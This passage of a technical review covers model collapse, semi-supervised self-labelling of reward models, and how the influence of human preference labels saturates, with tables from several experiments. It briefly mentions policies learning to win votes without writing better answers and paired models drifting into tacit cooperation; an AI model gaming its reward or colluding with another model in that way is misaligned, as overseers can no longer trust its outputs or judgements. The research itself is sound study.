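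Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, are much more pessimistic. They also use linear regression, but their synthetic labels come from a wrong rule, not just a noisy one. If c² now stands for the average squared gap between the wrong rule and the true one, and p₂ for the synthetic share of the data, the test error is approximately

σ²d/n + p₂²c²

where σ² is the label noise, d the number of parameters and n the total number of examples. More data shrinks the σ²d/n term but leaves p₂²c² untouched. With 99% synthetic labels, 98% of the wrong rule's squared error remains however large the dataset becomes. With 1% synthetic labels there is still a floor, but it is only one ten-thousandth of c².

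Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 language models on mixtures of original and generated stories. Even moderate amounts of good synthetic text slowed the improvement from additional data. The researchers predicted a plateau but did not observe one in that experiment.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error keeps growing over rounds, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether it keeps falling as the dataset grows. This difference explains how *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) can claim that 1% real data changes the outcome while *Strong Model Collapse* warns that 1% synthetic data can be enough to stop the error from falling.

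### From generated text to preference labels

Not all of this applies to reward models. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists three causes of collapse: finite samples that lose rare events, models too simple for the data, and biases in the training procedure. Soft labels avoid the sampling problem because the model records its probability instead of drawing a label from it. Drawing each label at random would cause the problem, but very slowly. *Position* (2025) calculates that a model repeatedly fitted to D of its own samples collapses onto a single outcome after a number of rounds proportional to D times the entropy of the initial distribution. For 9,900 labels and a starting probability of 0.80, with no corrections, collapse would take on the order of 5,000 rounds.

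Ordinary hard labels are not drawn at random either, since the model always picks the answer it ranks higher. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left to future work both this deterministic case and the case where people filter the generated data, as in RLHF. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about the two conditions that matter most here.

Their advice to keep old data can backfire when the oldest data contain the mistake that people are trying to correct, as the oldest self-labels do in the worked example. The advice works for text because the first training set is sound. Suppose the developer keeps every round's soft self-labels and adds 100 new human corrections each time. The probability of A is then multiplied by 1 − 0.01/t in round t, so it is still 0.76 after 100 rounds and 10,000 human corrections. If the developer had instead replaced the self-labels every round and reused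 the original 100 corrections, the probability would have fallen to 0.29.

Published methods differ in how they treat labels from earlier rounds. He et al. start each round with only the seed set, then add new self-labels. *GRAM-R²* merges each round's output with the existing data. *ConsistRM* (2026) averages the labels from earlier rounds and combines the result with the model's current preference. Averaging protects against random fluctuations in the labels, but it should also slow any correction that has to overturn earlier labels.

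The result in *Strong Model Collapse* transfers more directly, since it concerns a wrong labelling rule applied to the same kind of inputs. Dohmatob and colleagues also consider a loop in which each model labels the synthetic data for the next, and real data enters every round. The initial squared error then decays as p₂^(2t), where p₂ is the synthetic share and t is the number of rounds. For a synthetic share of 99%, this is 0.99^(2t), the square of the 0.99^t decay in the worked example. But when they tried the scheme with half real data, it did worse than training on the real half alone. As the real share approaches zero, the initial error stays and further noise builds up.

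Labels from another AI model introduce a different risk. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from each other. In one example, a model receives a large share of natural data but also learns from a model in a group that trains only on its own members' output, and the first model still collapses. A reward model with a reasonable supply of human labels could face a similar risk if its AI labeller belongs to such a group.

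### Does the loop need a signal from outside?

In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) argue that a system that generates its own training data has no internal criterion for telling good data from bad, because an answer can be coherent and still be wrong. They don't think adding a second model solves this, since the two tend to drift into tacit cooperation. That claim rests on an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, so it needs independent support. They argue that the selection signal should instead come from outside the model, follow from the consequences of its actions, and be hard to manipulate. Human preference labels only partly meet this standard. They come from outside the model, but a policy can learn to win votes without writing better answers.

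*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, finds that self-training works where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades elsewhere. The survey ranks possible signals from formal verifiers down to a model's assessment of itself, and reports that demonstrated improvement is strongest at the top of this ranking and weakens further down. Reward models often have to rely on the weaker signals, because no program can check, for example, which of two condolence letters is better. However, the literature is very young, with 74% of the surveyed papers dating from 2026, and a single annotator classified them.

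*ABC-Align* (2026) argues on statistical grounds that removing a labelling model's consistent errors requires an external anchor. It cites a 2025 proof that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half, however many machine labels are available. In self-training, the model judges itself, so this limit would apply.

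The opposing view is that a model can often produce better answers than it typically does. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* describes the gains from self-improvement as computational rather than statistical, because the model learns nothing new about the world but good answers it could already produce become easier to sample. It cites a sampling method that draws on the original model's power distribution and, without further training, rivals strong reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Wang and colleagues' method also works without being given correct answers, and it matched or beat the best comparable method in 24 of 30 settings on mathematical and knowledge-based questions.

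These successes depend on the model's favourite answer being right more often than not. Human corrections are most needed on the pairs where that answer is wrong, and on those pairs an internal signal trains the model towards the wrong answer. Filtering can remove this problem only if the filter brings in outside information. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) describes filtered training data as the product of the model's own distribution and an acceptance rule. If people or a program set that rule, even a yes-or-no judgement can change what the model learns. If the rule is the model's own confidence, both factors come from the model, and its confident mistakes pass through the filter.

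## How well have a few human labels worked in experiments?

A model's confident mistakes do little damage if they are rare, and only experiments can show how rare they are. In the usual test, researchers take a labeled preference dataset and hide most of the labels. They train a reward model on the labels that are left and use it to label the other pairs. They then compare the final model with one trained on all the original labels.

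### Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling

In 2024, He and colleagues ran this test on about 700,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets. They trained Llama3-8B on 43,750 of the labels, one-sixteenth of the total, and had it label the other pairs. In each round, they retrained the original Llama3-8B checkpoint on the seed set and the self-labels that passed the 80% confidence filter. Restarting avoids repeated passes over the same pairs, which tend to make large models overfit.

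They ran three rounds and did the same for Gemma-2B with 175,000 seed labels. They also tested PairRM, a reward model with 0.4 billion parameters, on a different dataset. Its developers had already trained it to predict preferences, so it received no seed labels. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, where guessing would score 50%.

| Stage | Llama3-8B (43,750 labels) | Gemma-2B (175,000 labels) | PairRM (no labels) |
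|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 52.0% | 48.3% | 58.0% |
| Seed labels only | 68.8% | 52.4% | – |
| Round 1 | 79.0% | 55.3% | 68.7% |
| Round 2 | 82.8% | 62.2% | 69.0% |
| Round 3 | 84.2% | 62.5% | 70.1% |
| All labels | 86.2% | 65.8% | – |

Self-training closed 88% of the gap between the seed model and the model trained on fully labelled data for Llama3-8B, and 76% for Gemma-2B. Gemma-2B levelled off after the second round. Llama3-8B kept improving, but its gain fell from 10.2 points in the first round to 1.4 in the third.

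Llama3-8B scored 83.7% when trained on 175,000 labels without self-training, half a percentage point below its score with 43,750 labels and three rounds of self-training. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty from a test set of 2,985 pairs, so self-training improved the model about as much as 131,000 more labels did. But He and colleagues chose the smaller seed set because 175,000 labels left little room for improvement, so a developer who already has that many should expect a much smaller gain from self-training.

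By the last round, the seed labels made up only 12% of Llama3-8B's training data, yet the model kept improving. In the worked example with a 10% human share, every human label contradicted the model, and the hard self-labels outweighed the corrections. Llama3-8B had learned to label from the seed set, so its labels mostly agreed with the human ones. The experiment shows that a model can keep improving with a small share of human labels when its own labels don't conflict with them, but it doesn't test the harder task of reversing a mistake.

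These runs also provide some evidence against confirmation bias. After the seed stage, Gemma-2B was underconfident, meaning it was right more often than its probabilities implied. Three rounds of self-training raised its confidence and brought its probabilities closer to its accuracy. If self-training had mainly raised its confidence in its mistakes, its probabilities would have moved further from its accuracy.

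However, these averages combine very different scores across categories. After training on 175,000 labels, Gemma-2B got 91% of the ordinary chat pairs right but only 36% of the hard chat pairs and 31% of the safety pairs, both worse than guessing. Three rounds of self-training raised the safety score to 54% but left hard chat at 36%. He and colleagues attribute the gap between ordinary and hard chat to answer length, because the better answer tends to be longer in the ordinary pairs and shorter in the hard ones. Even training on the full set of labels raised Gemma-2B's hard chat score only to 37.5%. Nearly all of the model's gain in the second round of self-training came from reasoning, where its score fell by 10 points in the first round and then rose by 27.

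The strangest result came from PairRM, whose accuracy on safety pairs rose from 40% to 84% in one round, although PairRM itself supplied every label in that round. He et al. suggest that the unlabelled data filled a gap in its original training. But new pairs don't show which answer is safer if the model supplies the labels. PairRM may have been right about the safety pairs on which it was confident, and wrong mostly about those that the filter removed. Whatever the cause, self-training can evidently reverse many rankings without human corrections, so lock-in is not inevitable.

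He and colleagues also tested whether the better reward model produced a better policy. They labelled the same data with the self-trained and seed-only versions of the Gemma-2B reward model, then trained a policy on each set of labels. GPT-4 graded the answers on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions scored out of 10. The policy scored 1.41 before training, 1.76 after training with the seed-only reward model, and 2.29 with the self-trained one. All three scores are very low, so we can learn little from them about policies good enough to use.

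### Who made the original labels?

He and colleagues describe their method as a way to reduce human annotation, and they treat the labels in their eight datasets as correct. The mixture of datasets comes from *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which lists who labelled each one. By that list, people labelled about 273,000 pairs and GPT-4 labelled about 524,000, or two-thirds of the total. (The sum exceeds the 700,000 pairs that He and colleagues report, so the proportions in their version may differ.) If the Llama3-8B seed set was a random sample of this mixture, only about 15,000 of its 43,750 labels came from people.

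The human labels also vary in kind. About 93,000 come from votes on Reddit comments. Dong and colleagues turned these votes into preferences by keeping pairs where one comment scored more than twice as high as the other. In another dataset, people rated single answers for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and the developers derived comparisons from the ratings.

The comparison with full labelling therefore mostly shows how well a model can reproduce GPT-4's judgements from a sample of them. This may be easier than reproducing human judgements. If AI labels have low noise and high bias, as the rule of thumb says, a model can learn more of the pattern behind them from a small sample, including the biases. He and colleagues didn't report results separately for the human-labelled datasets.

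### Self-Evolved Reward Learning

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) report separate results for human labels in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*. They tested three language models on four datasets, one at a time. For each dataset, they fine-tuned the language model on the preferred answers from 30% of the preference pairs. They used another 65% for reward modelling, but gave the reward model the labels of only 15% of the pairs.

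The reward model gives each answer a probability of being good, and the method uses two rules to choose which self-labelled pairs to keep. The easier rule requires one answer to score above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. If too few pairs meet it (the example given is 600), the method switches to pairs whose scores differ by at least 0.3, even if both answers look good or both look bad. Training stops when too few pairs meet either rule. Each round adds the new pairs to those from earlier rounds.

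The thresholds are less strict than they look. A sigmoid turns the raw scores into these probabilities, so a pair that barely passes the easier rule has a raw-score margin of 0.40. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the model is then 60% confident in the winner, well below the 80% that He and colleagues required. The rule for harder pairs requires a margin of at least 1.24, or 78% confidence.

The loss also differs from the Bradley–Terry loss. Training minimises max(0, Δ − m), where m is the margin in favour of the chosen answer and Δ is a target margin. Once m exceeds Δ, the pair contributes no gradient or curvature, so it doesn't counteract a correction unless m falls below Δ again. Dilution should therefore be weaker than with the Bradley–Terry loss.

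The next table shows the average accuracy of the three models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B) on test pairs from the same dataset. The seed sizes are calculated from the dataset sizes and proportions in the paper.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Seed labels | Seed only | After self-training | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness | People | 11,500 | 57.5% | 69.0% | 69.8% |
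| Summaries | People | 17,500 | 59.0% | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 9,800 | 63.5% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| Stack Overflow | Users' votes | At least 290,000 | 67.6% | 70.0% | 69.4% |

On the two datasets labelled by paid annotators or volunteers, self-training gave nearly all the benefit of labelling every example, so the method does not depend on GPT-4's consistency. On Stack Overflow, self-training had little room to help because Llama 3 8B already did as well with only the seed labels as with all of them.

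Most of the improvement came early. The first round added 4.5 points on average. The second added the least, and Llama 2 13B lost accuracy on UltraFeedback in that round. Huang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to training on more of the same easy pairs. Accuracy rose again in the third round, when they switched to the rule for harder pairs.

They also varied the seed for Llama 3 8B on the helpfulness data:

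| Seed labels | Accuracy after self-training |
|---|---|
| 15%, from people | 68.6% |
| 15%, from GPT-4o | 67.6% |
| 60%, from people | 71.8% |
| All labels from people, no self-training | 70.5% |

Using four times as many human labels added 3.3 points, so additional human labels were still useful alongside the self-labels. But seed labels from GPT-4o worked almost as well as human ones, so it is hard to attribute the result to anything specific to human judgement. A test set of typical pairs may contain few cases where people and GPT-4o disagree systematically, and developers would most want human corrections in those cases.

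The claim that the method needs only 15% of the human labels leaves out the labels used for fine-tuning. That stage used preferred answers chosen with the labels on another 30% of the dataset, so people's choices on about 40% of all pairs shaped the final reward model. The fully labelled model started from the same fine-tuning, so comparing the two is still fair. However, a developer with only the seed labels could not reproduce the setup.

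The seed models may have been undertrained as well as short of labels, since they scored only 57.5% on pairs from the same dataset after training on 11,500 labels. If so, later rounds may have helped partly by adding training steps. Training on the seed labels alone for the same number of extra steps would show how much of the improvement came from the additional training.

Huang and colleagues offer a proof that accuracy never falls from one round to the next, provided that the first model beats guessing and more than half of its confident labels are right. Those conditions are too weak, because training a 70% accurate model with 55% accurate labels could easily make it worse. The drop for Llama 2 13B shows that accuracy can fall in practice. Elsewhere in the paper, they say a rigorous analysis is still needed.

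The differences were small when the reward models were used to train policies. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o compared two Llama 3 8B policies. The one trained with the self-trained reward model won 30% of comparisons against the one trained with the fully labelled reward model, lost 36% and tied the rest. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, 73% of comparisons were ties. But 76% were ties even against a model that had received no reinforcement learning, so this test could hardly have detected a difference between the reward models.

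### Spread Preference Annotation

*Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used a much smaller seed set of 2,000 labels. The paper calls these labels human-annotated, but they come from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 made the judgements. The experiment therefore tests a small seed set but includes no human preference labels.

It also has no separate reward model. The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs directly. DPO treats the quantity

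β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

as the reward for answer y, where π is the current model and π₀ a reference model. An answer has a high reward if training has made it more likely than it was under the reference model.

Kim and colleagues started with Mistral-7B, already fine-tuned to follow instructions, and trained it on the seed pairs. For each new prompt, the model wrote two answers, and the one with the higher reward became the winner. DPO on these pairs produced the next model, which did the same with new prompts. The three rounds used 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 prompts. To limit damage from wrong labels, they softened the labels of the 10% of pairs on which the model was least confident, though this added only about one point to the final result.

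The seed labels appear only in the first stage, so they can influence later rounds only through the model's own labels. The table shows how much influence remained, measured by the model's win rate against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, with and without an adjustment for answer length. GPT-4 also judged the comparisons.

| Seed labels | Seed only: win rate | After two rounds: win rate | Seed only: length-adjusted | After two rounds: length-adjusted |
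|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 500 | 5.5% | 11.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| About 1,000 | 5.5% | 13.7% | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| 2,000 | 7.7% | 19.9% | 9.0% | 16.2% |
| About 6,000 | 9.3% | 23.8% | 11.4% | 18.5% |

With 6,000 seed labels instead of 500, the win rate was 3.8 points higher before self-training and 12.5 points higher after two rounds (3.5 and 8.2 points when adjusted for length). So the influence of the seed labels grew, even though the model never trained on them again. This agrees with the theory that self-training amplifies whatever the model already prefers. Self-training would presumably amplify errors in the seed labels too.

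Kim and colleagues' choice of reference model helps explain how the influence of the seed labels persists. They took the model from the first round and tried several ways of labelling pairs for the second. The win rate was 19.6% with the original model as the reference model π₀, 17.7% with the model from the previous round, and 12.4% when they used no reference model and judged answers by their probability alone. Comparison with the original model captures everything that preference training has changed, including what the model learned from the seed labels. Raw probability also reflects the model's general writing habits.

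With 2,000 labels, the third round raised the win rate slightly, from 19.9% to 21.1%, but lowered the length-adjusted rate from 16.2% to 15.4%. It therefore seems to have made answers longer without making them better. Length also explains much of the gain for Llama-3-8B, whose win rate was 9.5 points higher than the seed-only model's but only 0.9 points higher after adjusting for length.

The final model beat Zephyr-7B-β, which had the same base model but used all the UltraFeedback labels and won 10.0% of comparisons (11.8% after the length adjustment). Zephyr learned from a fixed set of answers, while Kim and colleagues' model learned from its own new answers in every round, so the result doesn't show that 2,000 labels are better than 60,000. To separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the new answers, Kim and colleagues ran the same loop with labels from PairRM, a fixed reward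 model, and the resulting model won only 9.5% (11.9% adjusted). They think PairRM became less reliable as the policy's answers moved away from PairRM's training data. But Dong and colleagues cite another Mistral model, trained on PairRM's labels, that reached 26.4% after the length adjustment. The weak result for PairRM may therefore depend on the starting model or other details of the setup.

A model can also label its own answers by judging them in words. The best-known example is *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024). Kim and colleagues argue that this works only if the model is already large and well aligned. When they used Mistral-7B's written judgments in their own loop, the win rate was 9.2%, though this is weak evidence about the larger models for which the approach was meant. The judgments also depend on what the model has already learned about good answers,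 so the seed labels influence them less directly than they influence the DPO reward.

Kim and colleagues also ran their method without seed labels, using a version of Mistral-7B that its developers had fine-tuned further. The win rate rose from 6.3% to 9.8%. Some of the improvement in the other experiments may therefore come from preferences the model already had rather than from the seed labels.

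### Later work with fewer or more labels

*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct trained with 1% of the UltraFeedback labels (about 600 of 60,000 pairs) consistently beat strong baselines trained with 10%. The rest of its training data was single answers from instruction-tuning datasets. The method estimates how the rewards of winning and losing answers are distributed in the labelled pairs, and finds the reward cut-off that would misclassify the fewest answers. It then labels the single answers above the cut-off as winners and those below it as losers.

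At the start, the labelled pairs have all the weight in the loss. Their weight then decays exponentially until it equals their share of the data, so a labelled pair ends up counting no more than a self-labelled answer, which is the condition under which dilution is worst. The good results suggest that the early training had already set the direction, as in Kim and colleagues' loop. But the single answers may contain information about quality that the 600 labels do not, since the paper describes such instruction-tuning data as rich in expert knowledge. Baselines that learned only from labelled pairs had no access to that information.

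*PerSPL* (2026), which trains reward models for individual users, instead gives the labelled pairs a fixed share of the loss after the first round, however many self-labels are added. It also starts each round with a randomly initialised reward model, so the old model can affect the new one only through the labels it produced. Training on a correction therefore doesn't have to undo parameter changes from earlier rounds.

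Some recent methods add self-training to a very large labelled set. *GRAM-R²* first trains a helper model on about 40,500 preference pairs with written reasons. The helper then writes reasons for a million other labelled pairs, and the reward model trains on these. After this training, the reward model labels three batches of 500,000 pairs. With Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting model scores 6.9 to 10.1 points higher than ordinary reward models on RM-Bench, another public test. That gain includes the effect of learning to write reasons, so it cannot be attributed to the self-labels alone.

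### Can benchmarks detect the effect of human labels?

The evidence for semi-supervised reward modelling is mainly benchmark accuracy. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, which studies models that judge text about images. They trained reward models without human preference labels by taking captions from the web, changing a fact in each one, such as the colour of a fence, and treating the original as the better caption. They did use labelled data to choose which layer of the underlying model to read. Their largest version beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on one benchmark and at least matched it on two others.

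They then split the altered captions in half by whether another image model could detect the change, and trained a reward model on each half. The two models did about equally well on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points when judging whether captions mentioned things not in the image. Retraining a reward model on a policy's own captions, labelled by automatic checks, reduced such errors by 5.1 points on a standard measure but lowered the reward model's scores on every reward benchmark.

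A benchmark score can therefore stay the same or fall when a policy's behaviour improves. Li and colleagues worked with images and small linear reward models, so the size of the effect may be different for text. But the problem is serious for human corrections, because they usually concern a particular kind of mistake. If a hundred corrections fix a reward model's judgement of medical advice, its score on a benchmark with few medical questions may hardly change. The score may also hardly change if self-training later restores the mistake.

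The results also look better because the seed and test data are similar. Huang and colleagues drew the seed labels, the unlabelled pairs and the main test pairs from the same dataset. They also tested models trained on UltraFeedback on RewardBench, where averaging the category scores puts the self-trained and fully labelled models within about 1.2 points of each other. The paper's own overall averages differ by more, and don't match the category scores beside them. The small gap between the averaged category scores is reassuring about general chat, but RewardBench and UltraFeedback cover many of the same kinds of question. Neither test shows what happens when the unlabelled data come from a field that the seed labels don't cover.

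### Seed labels and later corrections

In all of these experiments, the researchers fixed the labelled set before self-training began, so these seed labels helped determine the first self-labels. A correction added in the third round can be identical to a seed label as data, but by then the self-labels already contain the mistake it is meant to correct.

A random seed set also covers the whole range of the data, and a reasonable model would agree with most of its labels, whereas corrections concentrate where the model is wrong. Each correction therefore has a larger gradient, but self-labels on similar pairs are likely to conflict with it. He et al. found that Gemma-2B's accuracy after one round of self-training rose steadily as the labelled share of the data increased from one-sixteenth to all of it, and that half the labels worked almost as well as full labelling. This is good evidence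 for collecting more seed labels, but it doesn't show how many corrections a developer would need after the model has labelled its own data for several rounds.

Companies do collect human labels repeatedly. Dong and colleagues point to Anthropic's early Claude models and Meta's Llama 2, for which people judged answers from successive versions of the policy. But people supplied the preferences at each stage, so the new labels were not mixed with self-generated ones. Dong and colleagues could not afford human labels for their own version of the procedure, so they used a fixed preference model instead.

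The two methods should differ in how well they take in late corrections. He and colleagues return to the original checkpoint and relabel the whole pool every round, so a correction would have to overcome only the latest self-labels. Kim and colleagues continue from the previous model, whose parameters already reflect all the earlier rounds. To test the effect of timing directly with either method, researchers could plant a known error in the seed labels, run two rounds of self-training, and then add a fixed number of corrections. Comparing this with a second run that adds the same corrections before the first round would show how much influence they lose by arriving late.

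## Does the influence of new human labels saturate?

When a developer keeps collecting human labels, later batches usually change the reward model less than the first one did. This has four possible causes, each of which calls for a different response.

The model may already agree with the new labels. A label that confirms a confident ranking produces almost no gradient, so a thousand more of them change very little. Machine labels may also dilute the human ones, as in the worked example where 100 unanimous corrections lowered a probability by less than one percentage point. Or the learning curve may be flattening because the model has already learned most of what labels of this kind contain. Finally, there may be a limit on accuracy that more labels cannot raise, perhaps because the labellers disagree among themselves, the network is too small, or the labels have no bearing on the preference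 that is wrong.

In all four cases, accuracy on a held-out human set rises slowly or not at all. To find the cause, the developer has to change something other than the number of labels and see whether new labels then raise accuracy faster.

| Cause | What the developer would observe | What should restore the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The model gives the new labels a high probability before training on them | Labels on pairs where people and the model disagree |
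| Dilution | The same labels move the model much further when it trains without the machine labels | More weight on human labels, or fewer machine labels |
| Flattening curve | With human labels alone, held-out loss still falls a little with each doubling | Many more labels |
| Ceiling | With human labels alone, held-out loss stays level over several doublings | A different base model, different labellers or different pairs |

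The dilution test should use similar held-out pairs, not the corrected pairs themselves.

Disagreement between people limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices, but their agreement rate alone does not determine that limit. Ouyang and colleagues' reward model predicted labellers' choices about as often as the labellers agreed with each other (72.6%). If a share q of people, more than half, prefer one of two answers, two random labellers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², while a perfect model, which always predicts the majority choice, is right with probability q. If every pair is equally contested, 72.6% agreement implies q = 0.84, and a perfect model would score 84%. If people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, a perfect model would score only 72.6%. A model whose accuracy stops rising near 72.6% as labels are added could therefore be at its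 ceiling or about eleven points below it. Collecting several labels per pair would show which is true.

### How much does each extra label add?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was an early study of how reward models improve with more labels. Using human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of them. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than guessing. Beyond that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

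Small datasets also mean fewer training steps, so Gao and colleagues tested whether that explained the threshold. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no better gold score than one pass, but one pass over four times as many comparisons gave a much better score.

The 2,000 figure is probably specific to the models of that time, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues noted that larger models did not cross the threshold much earlier, which contradicted other results inside OpenAI. More recent methods have done well with about 600 labels, though they also used other training data and started from a model that already followed instructions.

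*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives the newest curve. The researchers trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Each trained model then selected the answer it scored highest from up to 8,192 answers to a prompt. The researchers measured the gain as how much higher the 70-billion-parameter model scored that answer than the average answer. The best gain closely followed a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted to the data.

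They derive this shape from a simple theory. Suppose the true rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and only a fraction p of those are suitable for any given prompt. Since the comparisons say nothing about other answers, the policy can at best choose the highest of about 2pM draws. The expected maximum of that many draws grows as σ√(2 log(2pM)). The gain also depends on how far the policy may move from its starting point. If K is the permitted KL divergence, the average log ratio between the new and old probabilities of the new policy's answers, then

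gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit on K can make the influence of new labels seem to saturate. Once log(1 + 2pM) exceeds K, further comparisons no longer raise the bound. With p = 0.01, this happens at about 7,400 comparisons if K is 5 and about 1.1 million if K is 10. A developer who doubles the number of labels but keeps the policy equally close to its starting point could wrongly conclude that the new labels contain nothing useful.

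Below that limit, the value of a single label falls quickly, although the √(log M) curve has no ceiling. On that curve, the 100,000th comparison adds about 1/130 as much as the 1,000th. The gain from each tenfold increase shrinks more slowly. Going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by 0.42, and going from 6,000 to 60,000 raises it by 0.37.

The exact shape of the curve is less certain. For the smallest model, a formula with log M fitted almost as well as one with √(log M), explaining 99.0% of the variance compared with 99.2%. A straight line explained only 57%. Aouad and colleagues also drew labels at random from Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed about a third of them, and the curve kept roughly the same shape. So noise at a level people could plausibly produce doesn't seem to cause a plateau within this range.

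Aouad and colleagues' design mixes several effects. Every prompt came with 300 comparisons and every training update used 600, so the smallest run covered two prompts and made one update, while the largest covered 1,000 prompts and made 500 updates. They also used the 70-billion-parameter model's score to choose how many candidate answers to consider, whereas a developer would have to estimate the best number from held-out human labels. The labels came from one consistent judge, and they leave a test with human preferences to future work.

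In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on solutions to 11,000 mathematics questions. They either kept all the questions and varied the number of solutions per question from 5 to 40, or kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions. For a training set of a given size, more questions always worked better than more solutions per question. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, not which one people preferred, but the result suggests that if a developer has been collecting labels on the same few thousand prompts, a flat curve may only mean that new prompts are needed.

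Hou and colleagues also found a plateau during reinforcement learning. The policy's results in mathematics and programming rose quickly and then levelled off, although the reward model's scores for its answers kept rising. Using the reward model to pick the best of several answers improved results much more than training the policy on the reward model's scores. The reward model therefore contained useful information that the policy had not learned. A developer who looks only at the policy's results could blame the labels for a problem in the policy's training.

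### When the test measures a different preference

In Aouad and colleagues' experiment, the same judge supplied the labels and the test scores. Curves can look very different when the labels and the test come from different people. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The answer with more net votes in each pair was the winner.

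The models' loss was measured on twelve test sets. On tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as a fluent answer to the wrong question, models of all sizes kept improving with more data. On tests with a correct answer, the 72-billion-parameter model improved in every area, the 7-billion model improved on some tests but got worse on harder ones, and the 1.5-billion model did not improve on any. The labels were the same and only the network changed, so the limit on the smaller models came from the network.

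On tests of subjective preference, the loss soon stopped falling at every model size, and sometimes rose. These tests used votes from Chatbot Arena and judgements by GPT-4 and by trained annotators in HelpSteer2. As training continued, the models relied less on length and formatting, which Chatbot Arena voters and GPT-4 seem to reward. Wang and colleagues suspect that this mismatch explains the result. After a statistical adjustment for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on most of these tests, but more training data still didn't help. The adjustment hardly changed the results on HelpSteer2, so style can't be the whole explanation.

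Labels from other sources still affected these models. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on three public preference datasets, with and without the forum training beforehand. The table shows style-adjusted accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes and on pairs of programs.

| Fine-tuning data | Arena votes: no forum training | Arena votes: forum training | Code: no forum training | Code: forum training |
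|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 64.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% | 69.3% |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 | 65.1% | 66.9% | 67.3% | 70.2% |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 | 68.1% | 68.9% | 72.2% | 73.5% |

Without forum training, the largest dataset gave a code score 11.4 points above that of the smallest. With forum training, the difference was only 4.2 points. The influence of new labels saturated because much of the larger dataset agreed with what the model had already learned. On Arena votes, 7,000 careful human labels did almost as well as 100,000 labels from GPT-4. These results don't form a proper learning curve, since the datasets differ in origin and quality as well as size.

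Average accuracy can also hide the pairs on which labels still have an effect. Wang and colleagues split their StackExchange test pairs by whether people had preferred the longer or the shorter answer. On pairs where people preferred the longer answer, accuracy reached 82% very early and then stayed about level. On the other pairs, it started at 57% and kept rising with the logarithm of the amount of training data. Corrections tend to concern such exceptions, so a developer should plot a separate curve for them.

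### Cheap labels saturate first

If each additional good label helps less, a developer may do better to buy more labels of lower quality. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this choice in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They assumed notional prices of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for a weak one, though the labels they have in mind would cost far more. The weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a small language model, and the model they trained was Llama-3 8B.

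The tasks were yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is right. Llama trained first on the weak labels and then on a separate set of correct ones. For each budget, Mallen and Belrose looked for the mixture that gave the highest accuracy, and they found three regimes:

- With a very small budget, it was best to buy only weak labels, because the developer could not afford enough of either kind to finish training.
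- With a medium budget, it was best to buy many weak labels and some correct ones.
- With a large budget, it was best to buy only correct labels.

The next table gives their results for this basic method, averaged over three tasks. The last column is calculated from the rounded shares in the previous column.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Weak share of labels | Weak share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
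| $17 | 60% | 1.0 | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 1.0 | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 0.9 | About 47% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 0.3 | About 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0 | 0% |

The proportions of weak and correct labels are a misleading guide to how the money was divided. At $257, 90% of the labels were weak, but about half the budget went on roughly 135 correct ones. At $1,025, nearly all the money already went on correct labels. The best mixture at that budget is also less precise than the table suggests, because two variants of the method reached the same 82% with 90% weak labels.

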